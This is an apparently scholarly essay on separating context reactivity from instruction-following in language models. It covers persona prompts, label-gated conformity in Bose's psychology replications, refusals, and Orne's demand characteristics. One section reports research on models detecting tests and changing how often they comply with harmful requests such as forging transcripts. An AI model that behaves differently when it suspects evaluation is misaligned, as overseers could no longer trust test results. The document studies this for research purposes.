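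A fact may justify changing one part of an answer but not another. "You are talking to a lawyer" is a good reason to use legal terms without explaining them, but not to choose a different option in a multiple-choice test. Lutz and colleagues made a similar distinction between tasks. They expected answers to opinion surveys to differ between groups, as they do among real people, but treated systematic differences in self-descriptions as a sign of stereotyping.

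Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, applied this idea to role prompts. They argued that an expert role should not make a model worse in the expert's field, that performance should rise with the role's level of education or expertise, and that irrelevant details should have no effect. They tested nine models on 27 tasks with objective answers. Irrelevant details, such as "Your name is Gustavo" and "Your favorite color is green", lowered accuracy by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case.

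These prompts address the model as "you", but they contain no instruction that it could follow by getting a mathematics problem wrong, so compliance is unlikely to explain the drop. The robustness score takes the worst result from a group of irrelevant personas, so it would tend to fall below zero by chance. But even the smallest task had 200 questions, so chance is unlikely to explain a fall of 30 points. Part of the drop might still come from correct answers in an unexpected form, because a program extracted the answers by looking for set patterns.

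Deciding which changes are warranted is harder in open-ended advice. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o mini 1,140 questions with and without an expert role, and another model scored the answers from 1 to 5. The best method of choosing a role raised expert depth from 3.64 to 3.92 but lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.55. The overall average barely changed, from 4.39 without a role to 4.38 with one. Answers with a role scored 0.03 points higher on requests for advice and 0.12 points lower on requests for an explanation.

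Xiao and colleagues used role instructions, but mentioning a hospital could have the same effect of making answers deeper but less clear. The turnover question is a request for advice, so a more specialised answer might suit a hospital better.

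## Classic psychology experiments run with and without their names

Telling a model that it is taking part in a replication of a famous experiment doesn't instruct it to do anything, but a model that has read about the experiment may copy what the participants did. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) measures how much difference this makes, using PsyAgentBench, a benchmark that reruns well-known psychology experiments on language models. Bose has released the data from 41,904 trials.

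Bose's prompts either named the experiment or presented the same task as a routine exercise. They used either the textbook materials or invented ones, such as strings of symbols in place of lines or made-up commodities in place of real quantities. The invented versions matter because a model's training text describes the original experiments and their results. The prompts also assigned either no persona or one of two single-sentence personas, an agreeable one ("warm, cooperative, and values group harmony highly") or a disagreeable one ("skeptical, independent-minded, and comfortable disagreeing with others").

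Bose ran every experiment in all twelve combinations of these factors, which shows whether the effect of one depends on another. The persona sentences are role instructions. The experiment's name is harder to classify, because it states a fact about the situation but may also imply that the model should behave as participants usually do.

### Conformity and the name of the experiment

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a standard line. The answer was obvious, but several people secretly working for Asch had already given the same wrong answer. The real participants went along with the group on about a third of such trials. Bose replaced the group with a written transcript in which five scripted participants answer before the model.

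The table shows the percentage of trials in which each model gave the group's wrong answer, with 120 trials behind each figure.

| Model and materials | Unnamed, no persona | Named, no persona | Named, agreeable persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B, textbook | 0.0 | 83.3 | 96.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, invented | 0.0 | 39.2 | 85.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, textbook | 0.0 | 0.4 | 46.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, invented | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
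| Llama 3.1 8B, textbook | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, invented | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Without a persona, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B followed the group in 83.3% of trials when the prompt named the experiment and in none when it didn't. This is label gating, an effect that appears only when the prompt names the experiment. The two Llama models almost never followed the group, whether or not the prompt named the experiment.

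gpt-oss-120B doesn't seem to have misjudged the lines. In some replies it gave the correct length and wrote that it was following the group's consensus anyway. A model's account of its own answer isn't proof of what caused the answer, but it is hard to reconcile this one with simple confusion.

The two influences also don't simply add up. The group had no effect by itself, and the name could hardly have led the model to that particular wrong line unless a group had chosen it, but together they changed the model's answer in most trials.

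Why the name has this effect is less clear. The model may recognise a famous study and produce the behaviour it has learned to associate with participants. Or the name may work as an instruction, because "Asch conformity experiment" contains the word for the expected behaviour. Even a model with no training data about Asch could infer what to do from "conformity", and its wrong answers would then be a form of compliance. Bose treats label gating as the finding and recognition as only one interpretation of it.

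The results with invented materials give some support to the explanation that the model recognised the experiment. Conformity fell from 83.3% to 39.2% when symbols replaced the lines, even though the prompt still named the experiment. If the word "conformity" had acted as an instruction, it should have affected both versions equally. However, with the lines, the model conformed far more often than the roughly one third of the time Asch reported, so it wasn't simply repeating his figures. It may have reproduced the experiment's general lesson, that people follow the group.

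Two of the three models are Llama models, although Bose describes them as three families, and without a persona the name changed only gpt-oss-120B's behaviour. Bose nevertheless concludes that label gating extends beyond one architecture. Llama 3.3 conformed in 46.2% of trials when the prompt contained both the name and the agreeable persona. The paper's tables give no figure for that persona without the name, so they can't show whether the name was necessary or whether a sentence about valuing group harmony would have been enough.

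### Groups that sway models without a name

Bose suggests that some of the conformity in other studies may be a response to the label. This can't be the full explanation, because models also follow groups when the prompt mentions neither Asch nor conformity.

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, drew Asch's lines as rows of equals signs and showed twelve open models the same wrong answer from seven participants. The prompt described a study of line-length judgement without naming the experiment. The researchers counted only trials in which the model had found the right line on its own. When the models had to answer without reasoning, five of them followed the group more often than Asch's participants did (32%). These five were the only models tested with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so they must have included Llama 3.1 8B, although its rate in Bose's textbook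 version was 0.0% when the experiment was not named.

The tasks may explain the contradiction. One reply Bose describes gives a line's length as 15 units, so his prompt may have supplied the lengths as numbers, which are easy to compare. Counting equals signs is harder for a small model. On their own, models of up to 4 billion parameters chose the right line 48% of the time, compared with 96% for models of 27 billion or more. A model that was right partly by luck has less reason to keep its answer when seven others disagree.

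Soffer and colleagues also found that each model tended to conform most on the tasks that were hardest for the other models. Llama models made errors in up to 10% of the symbol trials even without a group, so difficulty should have made them conform more on those trials. But with the agreeable persona, Llama 3.3's conformity rate fell from 46.2% with lines to 3.8% with symbols. This makes Bose's explanation, that the model recalls the specific experiment, more plausible.

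An obviously wrong answer may be a poor way to detect a group's influence. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, asked six recent models to choose a missing word, with and without showing them the choices of up to ten other participants. The prompts didn't name an experiment. One sentence described a student's feeling when she saw trigonometry problems in an exam. On its own, GPT-6 Sol never chose "anxiety" over "dread", but it chose "anxiety" 96% of the time after five participants had done so. It never chose "excitement", however many participants chose it.

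When ten participants chose a word that the model already used some of the time, the model chose it more often, by an average of 49 percentage points across the six models. The increase was zero for words far in meaning from the model's favourite. A line of plainly the wrong length is more like a distant word ("excitement") than a close one ("anxiety"), so Bose's finding of zero conformity in gpt-oss-120B doesn't show that the model ignores groups in general. But a blank can often be filled acceptably by more than one word, and a model that follows others in choosing between them may be using their choices as information.

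Models may conform even without a group. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, asked six small open models a question, inserted six lines asserting a wrong answer, and asked again. When the lines had no speaker ("The answer is B"), the models abandoned 66.5% of their initially correct answers, compared with 10.3% when the prompt only asked them to double-check. The rate was 57.4% when the lines were attributed to numbered people and 79.4% when they were attributed to a panel of expert professors.

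Repeated text is therefore another confound in conformity tests. A model may treat an unattributed answer as the prompt writer's own claim and go along with it as an implied request, which would have little to do with peer pressure. Repetition wasn't enough to change gpt-oss-120B's answers in Bose's unnamed trials. Rerunning his named trials with the same wrong answers but no participants would show whether the model was conforming to a group or only to a repeated answer.

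### Framing, anchoring and sunk cost

Bose ran the other experiments only on gpt-oss-120B, the largest open model he could run reliably at this scale. The results show that, in this model, a label that greatly changes one kind of behaviour may leave another unchanged.

In the framing experiment, the model chooses between two responses to a disease outbreak, one with a certain outcome and one that is a gamble. People tend to prefer certainty when the prompt describes the outcomes as gains, and the gamble when it describes them as losses. The framing effect is the share of certain choices under gains minus the share under losses, about 0.50 in people. When the prompt didn't name the experiment, gpt-oss-120B nearly always chose certainty, and the effect was 0.020. When the prompt named it, the model chose certainty in 99.4% of gain trials and 37.5% of loss trials, an effect of 0.619.

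Unlike "conformity", the word "framing" doesn't indicate which option to choose. If the prompt named the effect without explaining it, the model must have already known how people usually respond. Recognition is therefore a better explanation here than an instruction contained in the name, though the model may still have inferred that it was being asked to act like a typical participant.

The named effect was larger with invented materials, at 0.787. If the model were only recalling the textbook result, the effect should have been smaller, but a model could apply a more general idea of what framing experiments are supposed to show to any scenario. Bose used only one fixed scenario for each kind of material, so the increase might come from some detail of the invented story.

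Anchoring followed a different pattern. In an anchoring experiment, a high or low number in the question pulls people's estimates towards it. The anchoring index is the difference between the estimates divided by the difference between the anchors. For example, if anchors of 100 and 500 produce estimates of 250 and 450, the index is 200/400, or 0.5, which is close to the 0.49 measured in people.

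Whether gpt-oss-120B knew the answer affected its anchoring far more than whether the prompt named the experiment. When it knew the answer, its median anchoring index was exactly zero under every persona, with or without the name. For invented quantities, the median was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model nearly repeated the anchor, and naming the experiment raised the index only slightly.

An index near 1 needn't indicate a bias. If a question about an imaginary commodity contains only one number, that number may be the best available guide. Bose gives this reading equal weight and notes that he hasn't tested questions to which the model partly knows the answer, where people still show anchoring. The median also doesn't reflect the 3 to 4% of trials with invented quantities in which the model rejected an implausibly small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude larger.

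The sunk-cost experiment tested whether money already spent on a failing project made the model more likely to continue. People continue about 35 percentage points more often after an investment. For gpt-oss-120B, the difference was zero in nine of the twelve combinations and never exceeded 1.9 percentage points in either direction, or about three answers out of 160. Neither naming the experiment nor using personas produced the effect. However, the prompts stated that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it would be more cost-effective, which left the model little to decide. A more balanced description might have given past spending more influence.

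Naming an experiment did not always work as an instruction to reproduce its result. It produced neither sunk-cost behaviour nor anchoring on facts the model knew, although in the conformity experiment the model gave up an answer it knew to be right. One possible reason is that Bose's named prompt called the task a study of anchoring bias. A model trained to be accurate may try to avoid a "bias" because the word describes a mistake, whereas "conformity" describes something a participant might do.

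Bose planned to give each experiment a single score for how well the model reproduced the human result, but dropped the idea because the score hid these differences. Jeong's pooled reactivity score has a similar weakness.

### When the persona sentence decides the outcome

In the reciprocity experiment, a scripted character makes a burdensome request of the model. In some trials, the character first does the model an unrequested favour. People are usually more willing to help someone who has just helped them. gpt-oss-120B complied in 100% of trials with the agreeable persona and about 0% with the disagreeable persona, whether or not it had received a favour. Neither the experiment's name nor its materials affected these results.

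The effect of a favour is the compliance rate after a favour minus the rate without one. This difference was zero under the agreeable persona and about zero under the disagreeable one, but that doesn't show that favours have no influence on the model. Under the agreeable persona, the model already complied every time, so a favour couldn't raise compliance. Under the disagreeable persona, compliance could have risen, but the persona sentence outweighed any influence the favour had. The experiment therefore measured what the model does when told to be cooperative or sceptical. Bose calls this persona dominance and left the experiment out of his main results.

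Only the trials without a persona could test reciprocity, and their results were inconsistent. The ratio for the favour's effect was in the expected direction in the named textbook version (1.23) but reversed in the unnamed invented version (0.77). Those two versions differ in both name and materials, so comparing them can't show which factor reversed the effect.

Bose also excluded an experiment on false consensus, in which people overestimate how many others share their preferences. The "others" were repeated runs of the same model, which didn't resemble a varied human population. The runs mostly agreed with one another, so the model's modest estimates of agreement looked 3.8 to 18.5 points too low.

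The personas also had strong effects in the conformity experiment, where the disagreeable sentence eliminated conformity in all three models. That sentence describes someone "comfortable disagreeing with others", and the experiment measures how often the model disagrees, so the prompt nearly supplied the answer, as in the personality check by Eder and colleagues. Bose therefore treats all his persona results as effects of an instruction and doesn't claim that the model simulated an agreeable or disagreeable person.

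The disagreeable persona's effect on framing is harder to explain as the model following a literal instruction, since the persona sentence doesn't mention gambles. When the prompt named the experiment, the framing effect was −0.319 for the textbook scenario and −0.456 for the invented one, so the model chose certainty less often for gains than for losses. (The paper's running text omits the minus sign from the first figure.) Perhaps the model had learned the experiment's usual result and, having been told to be independent-minded, did the opposite. The results without the name fit this explanation fairly well, since the effect was only 0.037 for the textbook scenario and −0.144 for the invented one.

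The framing effect can stay near zero while behaviour changes a lot. In the unnamed textbook trials, the model without a persona chose the certain option almost every time, while the model with the disagreeable persona chose it about half the time for both gains and losses. The framing effects were 0.020 and 0.037, nearly the same, because the persona reduced the share of certain choices by a similar amount in both frames.

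Bose rightly takes the results as evidence against a single tendency to be suggestible, because the disagreeable sentence eliminated conformity, reversed the framing effect and only slightly weakened anchoring. But instruction-following could produce the same uneven effects, because a sentence about disagreeing with others is directly relevant to a group's answer and has little to do with the price of an imaginary commodity.

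### Refusals as a filter on the answers

The minimal-group experiment divides people into groups on a trivial basis, such as whether they prefer paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, and asks them to allocate points. People still tend to favour their own group. Bose repeated the experiment with gpt-oss-120B. The textbook version used the two painters, and the invented version used nonsense groups chosen by a coin flip. The model often refused to allocate points, and how often it refused depended on the prompt.

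| Version | No persona | Agreeable persona | Disagreeable persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook, unnamed | 14.4% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| Textbook, named | 23.8% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Invented, unnamed | 19.4% | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| Invented, named | 10.0% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

Both one-sentence personas made refusals much less common, although one describes a cooperative character and the other a sceptical one. Bose writes that the model refused 5 to 12 times more often without a persona, but his figures vary more than that, with a ratio of only about 2.6 in the named invented version.

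Bose measured favouritism as the difference between the points the model gave to its own group and to the other group, divided by all the points available. A refusal contains no allocation, so Bose could calculate this only from the remaining answers. In the named textbook version, each combination had 160 trials. Without a persona, 38 ended in a refusal, leaving 122 answers. With the agreeable persona, only 4 did, leaving 156.

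Suppose the remaining answers showed average favouritism of 0.22 in both conditions, which is about what Bose found. If the model had split the points equally in every refused trial, the average over all 160 trials would be 0.17 without a persona and 0.21 with the agreeable one. If it had instead given every point to its own group in those trials, the averages would be 0.41 and 0.24. The same published score therefore leaves the model's favouritism much more uncertain without a persona, and the two conditions might differ substantially or hardly at all.

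The refused trials may not be a random selection. The model might be most likely to refuse when it would otherwise have favoured its own group, or when a trial's wording suggests discrimination. We can't tell these cases apart from the remaining answers, so Bose presents the refusals as his main finding and reports the favouritism scores with a warning. With the name included and without the disagreeable persona, those scores were 0.215 to 0.248 for the textbook groups and 0.134 to 0.146 for the invented ones, compared with about 0.35 in people. The disagreeable persona lowered them to about 0.08.

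Naming the experiment also changed the refusal rate when the model had no persona, raising it from 14.4% to 23.8% for the painters and lowering it from 19.4% to 10.0% for the invented groups. Bose suggests that the name made it clearer that the fictional task was a harmless exercise. Each change is only a little over twice its standard error, even if all the trials are treated as independent, and they are not fully independent because they reuse the same items. The opposite effects need to be replicated before they can support much of an explanation.

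Bose's program first recorded the refusals as unreadable answers because they contained curly apostrophes, while the program's list of refusal phrases used straight ones. Discarding the unreadable answers would have removed the refusals, which were the main result.

### The missing comparisons

Of the further tests Bose says his software could run, the most useful for studying label gating would give an experiment the wrong name, such as telling the model that Asch's line task is a study of anchoring. If the model still followed the group, mentioning any psychology study might be enough to produce the effect, but if it stopped, the effect would depend on which study was named. The reverse test would call an anchoring question a conformity experiment. A model that then gave up a fact it knew and repeated the anchor would probably be following the word "conformity", since the task has no group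 to conform to.

He also proposes testing whether the structure of an experiment can trigger the effect without a label. His unnamed textbook trials partly answer this. In them, a unanimous group gives an obviously wrong answer about a line, which is a strong clue to Asch's experiment, and gpt-oss-120B still ignored the group. But the model may not have recognised the experiment, and Bose didn't ask it. This is a separate question from how models behave when they infer that they are being tested.

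For the personas, Bose plans to replace the trait words with descriptions of behaviour. An agreeable character might be described as someone who remembers birthdays and brings soup to sick neighbours, with no mention of group harmony (an invented example). If conformity still rose, the overlap between the prompt and the outcome couldn't be the only cause. This test would rule out a literal instruction but not an implied request, because the model might still infer that it should act as such a person would, as with the biographies in *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*.

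Testing a persona that consists only of a name would help explain why the personas reduced refusals. The agreeable and disagreeable descriptions have little in common except that each gives the model a character, which may make group allocation seem more like a game and less like discrimination. If a name alone reduced refusals as much, any identity would be enough to produce the effect. Otherwise, something in the two descriptions must have made the model more willing to answer.

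## When a model infers what the experimenter wants

A model may infer what the user wants even from a prompt that contains no instructions. Instruction tuning rewards answers that people prefer, and people tend to prefer answers that fit what they meant, including what they left unsaid. Someone who writes "This comes from a hospital" before a question about staff turnover presumably has a reason for mentioning it, so the model may infer that they want advice about nurses in a clinical tone, and give it. If so, the answer changed because the model was following an implied instruction.

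This objection undermines the comparison between the invented models A and B. The comparison relied on A, the obedient model, hardly changing its answer when a hospital was mentioned in passing. If A infers unstated wishes and obeys them as readily as stated ones, the mention could change A's answer as much as it changes B's.

### The good subject

Psychologists have had the same problem with people. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, describes asking acquaintances for a favour and then telling them to do five push-ups. They typically asked "Why?", while people given the same instruction after agreeing to take part in an experiment typically asked "Where?" In another trial, Orne's group gave people about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, and told them to tear up every sheet they finished. They tended to continue for several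 hours, and explained afterwards that they thought it was something like an endurance test. These were informal trials with three or four people in a group.

Orne's explanation was that volunteers want the experiment to succeed, so they try to work out its purpose and behave as a "good subject" would, largely without being conscious of it. He used the term "demand characteristics" for all the cues that reveal the experiment's purpose. The procedure itself can provide some of them. If students take the same test before and after a treatment, any of them can guess that the researcher expects a change. A model that sees only the hospital version of a question, in a fresh conversation, at least lacks that cue.

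Orne suggested explaining a procedure to people who would never take part in it and asking them what the experimenter hoped to prove. If their guesses match what the real subjects did, cues in the procedure alone might explain the result.

Experimental economists reduce the problem partly by keeping context out of their instructions. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) lists context-neutral wording among the principles of human experiments, along with minimising the effects of what the experimenter seems to want. A reactivity test can't use neutral wording throughout, because it has to vary the context.

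### Faking hypnosis

Hypnotised people do what the hypnotist expects, perhaps because of the hypnosis or perhaps because they know how hypnotised people are supposed to behave. In *The simulation of hypnosis*, Orne (1971) explains how he tried to separate these two causes. He chose people who had repeatedly failed to enter hypnosis and had a colleague tell them to fake it. These subjects then went to a hypnotist who knew that some subjects were faking, but not which ones.

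The hypnotist had to be unaware of who was faking. People who had to fake hypnosis in front of someone who knew felt foolish and performed badly. When the hypnotist didn't know, Orne was surprised to find that at first he could tell fakers from hypnotised subjects no better than chance. The fakers matched the hypnotised subjects' feats of strength and put up with pain without flinching.

The fakers had the same cues as the hypnotised subjects but no hypnosis. Any behaviour they could reproduce might therefore have come from the cues, so it is not evidence for or against hypnosis. Orne complains that sceptics took the similarity between the groups to mean that hypnosis was only faking, while believers took it to mean that the fakers had been hypnotised. Interviews showed that the two groups had very different experiences.

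A similar "simulator" arm for language models would start with a model that barely reacts to its setting, confirmed over many questions and settings. Gemma 3, which has the lowest reactivity score in Jeong's table, is a candidate. The experimenter would give it the hospital and boardroom questions and tell it to answer as a model strongly affected by its surroundings would, without saying how such a model behaves. Someone who didn't know which answers were simulated would then compare them with those of a model that reacts without being told to, such as Phi-4-mini. If the simulator reproduced Phi-4-mini's shift between settings, the shift alone couldn't show that Phi-4-mini has reactivity separate from compliance.

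The test couldn't show that Phi-4-mini had been complying. A match would be unsurprising, since most language models can write in a hospital style on request. A mismatch would be more informative, for example if the reactive model made more arithmetic errors in one setting and the simulator didn't reproduce that difference. But Gemma might also fail to match because it is bad at imitation.

Using one model for both arms would remove the difference in skill but bring back a problem Orne had found in people. Subjects who could enter hypnosis were unsuitable as fakers, because they drew on their real hypnotic responses and couldn't always tell whether they were faking. A reactive model told to simulate reactivity would still be exposed to the hospital. Orne could resolve this by interviewing his subjects, but an interview can't resolve it for a model, because the model's report on its own answer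 may be another attempt to supply what the questioner wants.

### Can models tell what an experiment is for?

Orne's idea of describing a procedure and asking for its purpose is easy to try on models. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of simulations in which language models play the members of a group or society, did so on a large scale, covering 576 studies from 350 papers. It sets six requirements, two of which matter here. "Unawareness" means the models shouldn't know the hypothesis or how the researcher will judge the outcome. "Minimal control" means the prompt shouldn't push them towards the expected result. An instruction breaks the minimal control rule if, without it, the simulation could still run but the reported effect would probably disappear.

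To test unawareness, the auditors showed each study's instructions to six models and asked them what the simulation was about and what its expected result was. Three models then judged whether each reply had identified the experiment. To test minimal control, the auditors had the same six models look for text that steered the outcome.

| Model | Identified the experiment | Found steering text |
|---|---|---|
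| GPT-5.6 Terra | 64.2% | 72.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.4% | 58.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 72.0% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.6% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 | 62.7% | 52.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.9% | 45.1% |
| Average | 65.2% | 50.6% |

(The auditors published the opposite shares, so these are 100 minus their figures. The percentages fit a total of 475 studies, presumably because the others hadn't released enough of their prompts.)

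The models identified about 84% of the conformity studies but only 8% of those on crowd movement. In a pilot with older models and 39 papers, the average recognition rate was 50.8%, and the auditors conclude that the problem grows as models improve. That may be right, but the pilot used a different set of papers, which could explain part of the rise.

The steering figures are less reliable. GPT-5.6 Terra found steering in nearly three times as many studies as Gemini did, and the models' agreement with human judgement on a small sample ranged from poor to fairly good. The models tended to count any assigned personality as steering, whereas the human judges often accepted one as a way of making the simulated people differ. In *The PIMMUR Principles*, whether an assigned personality is acceptable depends on the research question. For example, making most players selfish would spoil a general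 study of cooperation, but not a study of how selfish people behave.

A model that can name an experiment when asked won't necessarily think of it while taking part, but there is some evidence that models do. In one simulation, agents given an explicit list of who was friends with whom frequently cited the psychologist Fritz Heider's theory of social balance in their reasoning before deciding whom to like. This resembles the effect of naming Asch's experiment to gpt-oss-120B, except that here the prompt didn't have to name the theory.

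### What changed without the steering

The auditors also reran five of the simulations. In one, agents passed on fake news after being told to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe what fits one's existing views. On average, 56.1% of them ended up believing the news, compared with 32.8% without the instruction. When the auditors reworded the prompts, the gap shrank to 16.1 points but was still clear, so it didn't depend on one choice of words. They say the original effect "largely collapsed" without the instruction, which overstates a drop of about two fifths. An experimenter who ran only the version with the instruction couldn't have known how much of the belief would remain without it.

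In a version of the telephone game, removing an instruction to pass the message on "as accurately as possible" made the message's meaning drift faster. The auditors also report no significant difference between agents with no instruction and agents told to be inaccurate. But that difference only narrowly missed significance (p = 0.079), and its estimated size (0.044) was four times the estimated effect of removing the accuracy instruction (0.011). The result therefore doesn't establish that the two groups behaved alike.

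The friendship simulation bears more directly on implied requests, because the original prompt revealed the theory without telling agents to follow it. When agents had to work out who liked whom from conversation, the share of balanced relationships, such as those where friends have the same enemies, fell from 60.7% to 34.4%. This redesign changed several things at once. Adding varied characters lowered the share by 14 points, and hiding the theory is credited with 26, the size of the whole fall. If the auditors made the changes one after another, as their description suggests, hiding the theory accounts for only about 12 of the 26 points.

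Recognising the experiment doesn't always affect the result, though. In a simulation of how social networks grow, a few agents became far more popular than the rest, and much the same pattern appeared when a redesign hid how many friends each agent had.

### Knowing that it is a test

A model may also infer that it is being tested without knowing what the test is for. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) studies three open models that write out their reasoning. The paper was earlier titled *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, after people's tendency to behave differently when they know someone is observing them.

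Researchers wrote 150 pairs of harmful requests, such as forging an academic transcript. One request in each pair named a real institution, such as Stanford University, and the other named an obviously fictitious one, such as "Test University". The researchers then edited each model's weights to make it more or less likely to reason about being tested, and counted how often it carried out the requests.

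| Model and institution | Unedited | More test-aware | Less test-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, real | 36.2% | 56.3% | 28.8% |
| QwQ-32B, fictitious | 69.7% | 85.2% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, real | 20.1% | 22.2% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, fictitious | 37.5% | 42.2% | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, real | 12.0% | 27.5% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, fictitious | 20.8% | 40.2% | 15.4% |

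Before any editing, all three models obeyed 1.7 to 1.9 times as often when the institution was fictitious. The instruction was the same in both versions, so the context changed how often the models complied. This may be reasonable, since a forged transcript from a university that doesn't exist can do little harm.

The edits had less uniform effects. Reducing test awareness made QwQ and the DeepSeek model obey less often, but it roughly doubled how often Qwen3 obeyed. Qwen3 may have been refusing partly because it suspected a test. Or the edit may have damaged its refusals more generally, since the edits that reduced awareness could be up to five times as strong as those that increased it. Testing an equally strong edit in an arbitrary direction would help distinguish these explanations. All three models also come from, or build on, the Qwen family.

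Larger models can often tell a test from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions such as whether the exchange came from an evaluation. It measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test record gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, with GPT-5.4 at 0.83 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.87. For each of these three companies, the newest model scored highest.

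The models may partly be recognising a writing style. In a further comparison, every model tested judged real sessions written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use, and which model wrote a session explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, because the question itself raises the possibility of a test. They did not measure whether models act on what they notice.

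### What an observer adds

These results complicate Jeong's comparison between prompts with and without an observer. Suppose one version of the turnover question adds that a colleague is reading the answer as it appears. If the answer changes, the model might be reacting to having an audience. But the colleague has nothing to do with staff turnover, so the model may also infer from the remark that the experimenter is interested in the effect of being watched, or that the exchange is a test.

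Orne had shown that the trappings of an experiment can affect people on their own. He left each volunteer alone for four hours in a comfortable, well-lit room with iced water and a sandwich. One group signed alarming release forms and had a red panic button, as in experiments on sensory deprivation. The other group had no button and was told that it was only a control group. Neither group underwent sensory deprivation, but 13 of 14 measures from tests used in that research differed between the groups in the direction Orne had predicted. Six of those differences were significant at a lenient 10% level.

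Models may also suspect a test when the prompt mentions no observer. In Abdelnabi and Salem's first set of harmful prompts, unedited models mentioned the possibility of a test in about 12 to 23% of cases, including some with realistic details. A model that already treats the plain question as a test may change little when an observer is added, and so look unreactive. How far this applies to Jeong's models is unknown, because they are much smaller and his questions are mostly harmless. A better control would mention a colleague who can't see the answer, so that both prompts include an irrelevant person but only one includes an audience.

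### Replies to the objection

Some reactions are hard to explain as obedience to an unstated wish. Some models convicted defendants more often if the defendants used African American English, and using that dialect doesn't plausibly imply that anyone wants a conviction. The objection that a model is only doing what it infers the experimenter wants is strongest when the inferred wish is sensible, such as a hospital wanting advice about nurses.

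An implied request leaves more for the model to decide than a stated one. An experimenter who writes "Act as a doctor" is telling the model to change its behaviour and roughly how. If the prompt says only "This comes from a hospital", the model must decide whether to change at all, and whether that means using technical terms, a gentler tone or a paragraph on night shifts. Two equally obedient models could choose differently, and the difference would reflect their own tendencies. The distinction is a matter of degree, since a model told to act as a doctor must still decide what doctors do.

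The result could also count as temperament even if the model inferred a request. Some people hear "It's cold in here" as a remark and others get up to close the window, and this difference between them is fairly stable. The definition of reactivity includes such changes in behaviour whatever their cause. But reactivity and compliance are then no longer separate by definition, because the model has to both notice an implied request and go along with it, and going along with it looks much like compliance.

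An experimenter could try to cancel the implied request by adding that the question comes from a hospital but the advice is for employers of every kind. If a model that reliably follows instructions still wrote about nurses, an attempt to give the experimenter the expected answer would be a poor explanation. If the model stopped writing about nurses, the result would be ambiguous, because it might have included them earlier in response to an implied request or left them out now because of the explicit instruction.

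Less obtrusive cues should also lower the risk, but only if they reveal less about what the experimenter expects. A hospital's name in an email signature gives less reason to infer a request than a sentence announcing the hospital. But Orne suspected that the most powerful cues were those that conveyed an experiment's purpose without being obvious. When people saw plainly what the experimenter wanted, they sometimes leaned the other way to be honest. Bose's most conspicuous cue, the name of Asch's experiment, did not make gpt-oss-120B do this, so models may differ from people. Showing the prompts to other models and asking them to guess the purpose, as in *The PIMMUR Principles*, would be an easy way to check how much a cue reveals.

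### If everything a model does is role-play

A more radical view is that models have no role-free behaviour to measure. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role Play with Large Language Models*, propose describing everything a conversational model does as playing a character. Their best-known example is a game of twenty questions in which the model claims to have thought of an object. If the user regenerates the model's final answer, it may name a different object that fits the same clues, because it never settled on one and was only producing what a player might say.

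On this view, the default assistant is also a character, drawn from the training text and shaped by later training. "Act as a doctor" and "This comes from a hospital" both influence which character speaks next. The first narrows the choice more, so a role instruction and a context change differ in degree. The invented biographies in *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* would fall between the two.

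A difference of degree can still be measured, and it can matter to a hospital that controls the instructions it gives a model but not what its staff mention in passing. Anyone who holds the role-play view also has to explain why models drifted back towards the ordinary assistant in the long conversations that Luz de Araujo and colleagues ran. If the assistant is a character, it is the one these models tend to return to, and a reactivity test is meant to measure something close to how readily a passing remark pulls a model away from it.

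## Checking against training and internal activity

A model may still take a remark about a hospital as a request for hospital advice, however carefully the experimenter words it. To avoid relying on wording alone, experimenters can change the model's training while keeping the prompt the same, or record the model's internal activity as it answers.

### Training a tendency, then ordering the opposite

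Liu and colleagues took the first approach in *More Than Just Style*. They trained two new versions of each of four instruction-tuned models: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen2.5 7B. One version leaned towards "Thinking", which stands for logic and consistency, and the other towards "Feeling", which stands for personal values and concern for others. Both are preferences from the Myers-Briggs personality questionnaire.

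The training used 12,159 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair suited to a Thinking character and the other to a Feeling character. The method, direct preference optimisation, adjusts a model's weights to make the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely. Swapping which answer was preferred produced the opposite tendency.

The researchers also wrote two role instructions, which they call personality prompts. They instruct the model to base decisions on "objective logic and consistency" in the Thinking prompt and on "empathy and personal values" in the Feeling prompt.

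In one task, a model chooses between a machine with one past result and a machine with three. The table shows how often Llama 3.2 3B chose the machine with one past result.

| Version of the model | Personality prompt | Chose the less-tested machine |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | None | 74.3% |
| Unmodified | Thinking | 78.6% |
| Trained towards Feeling | None | 31.3% |
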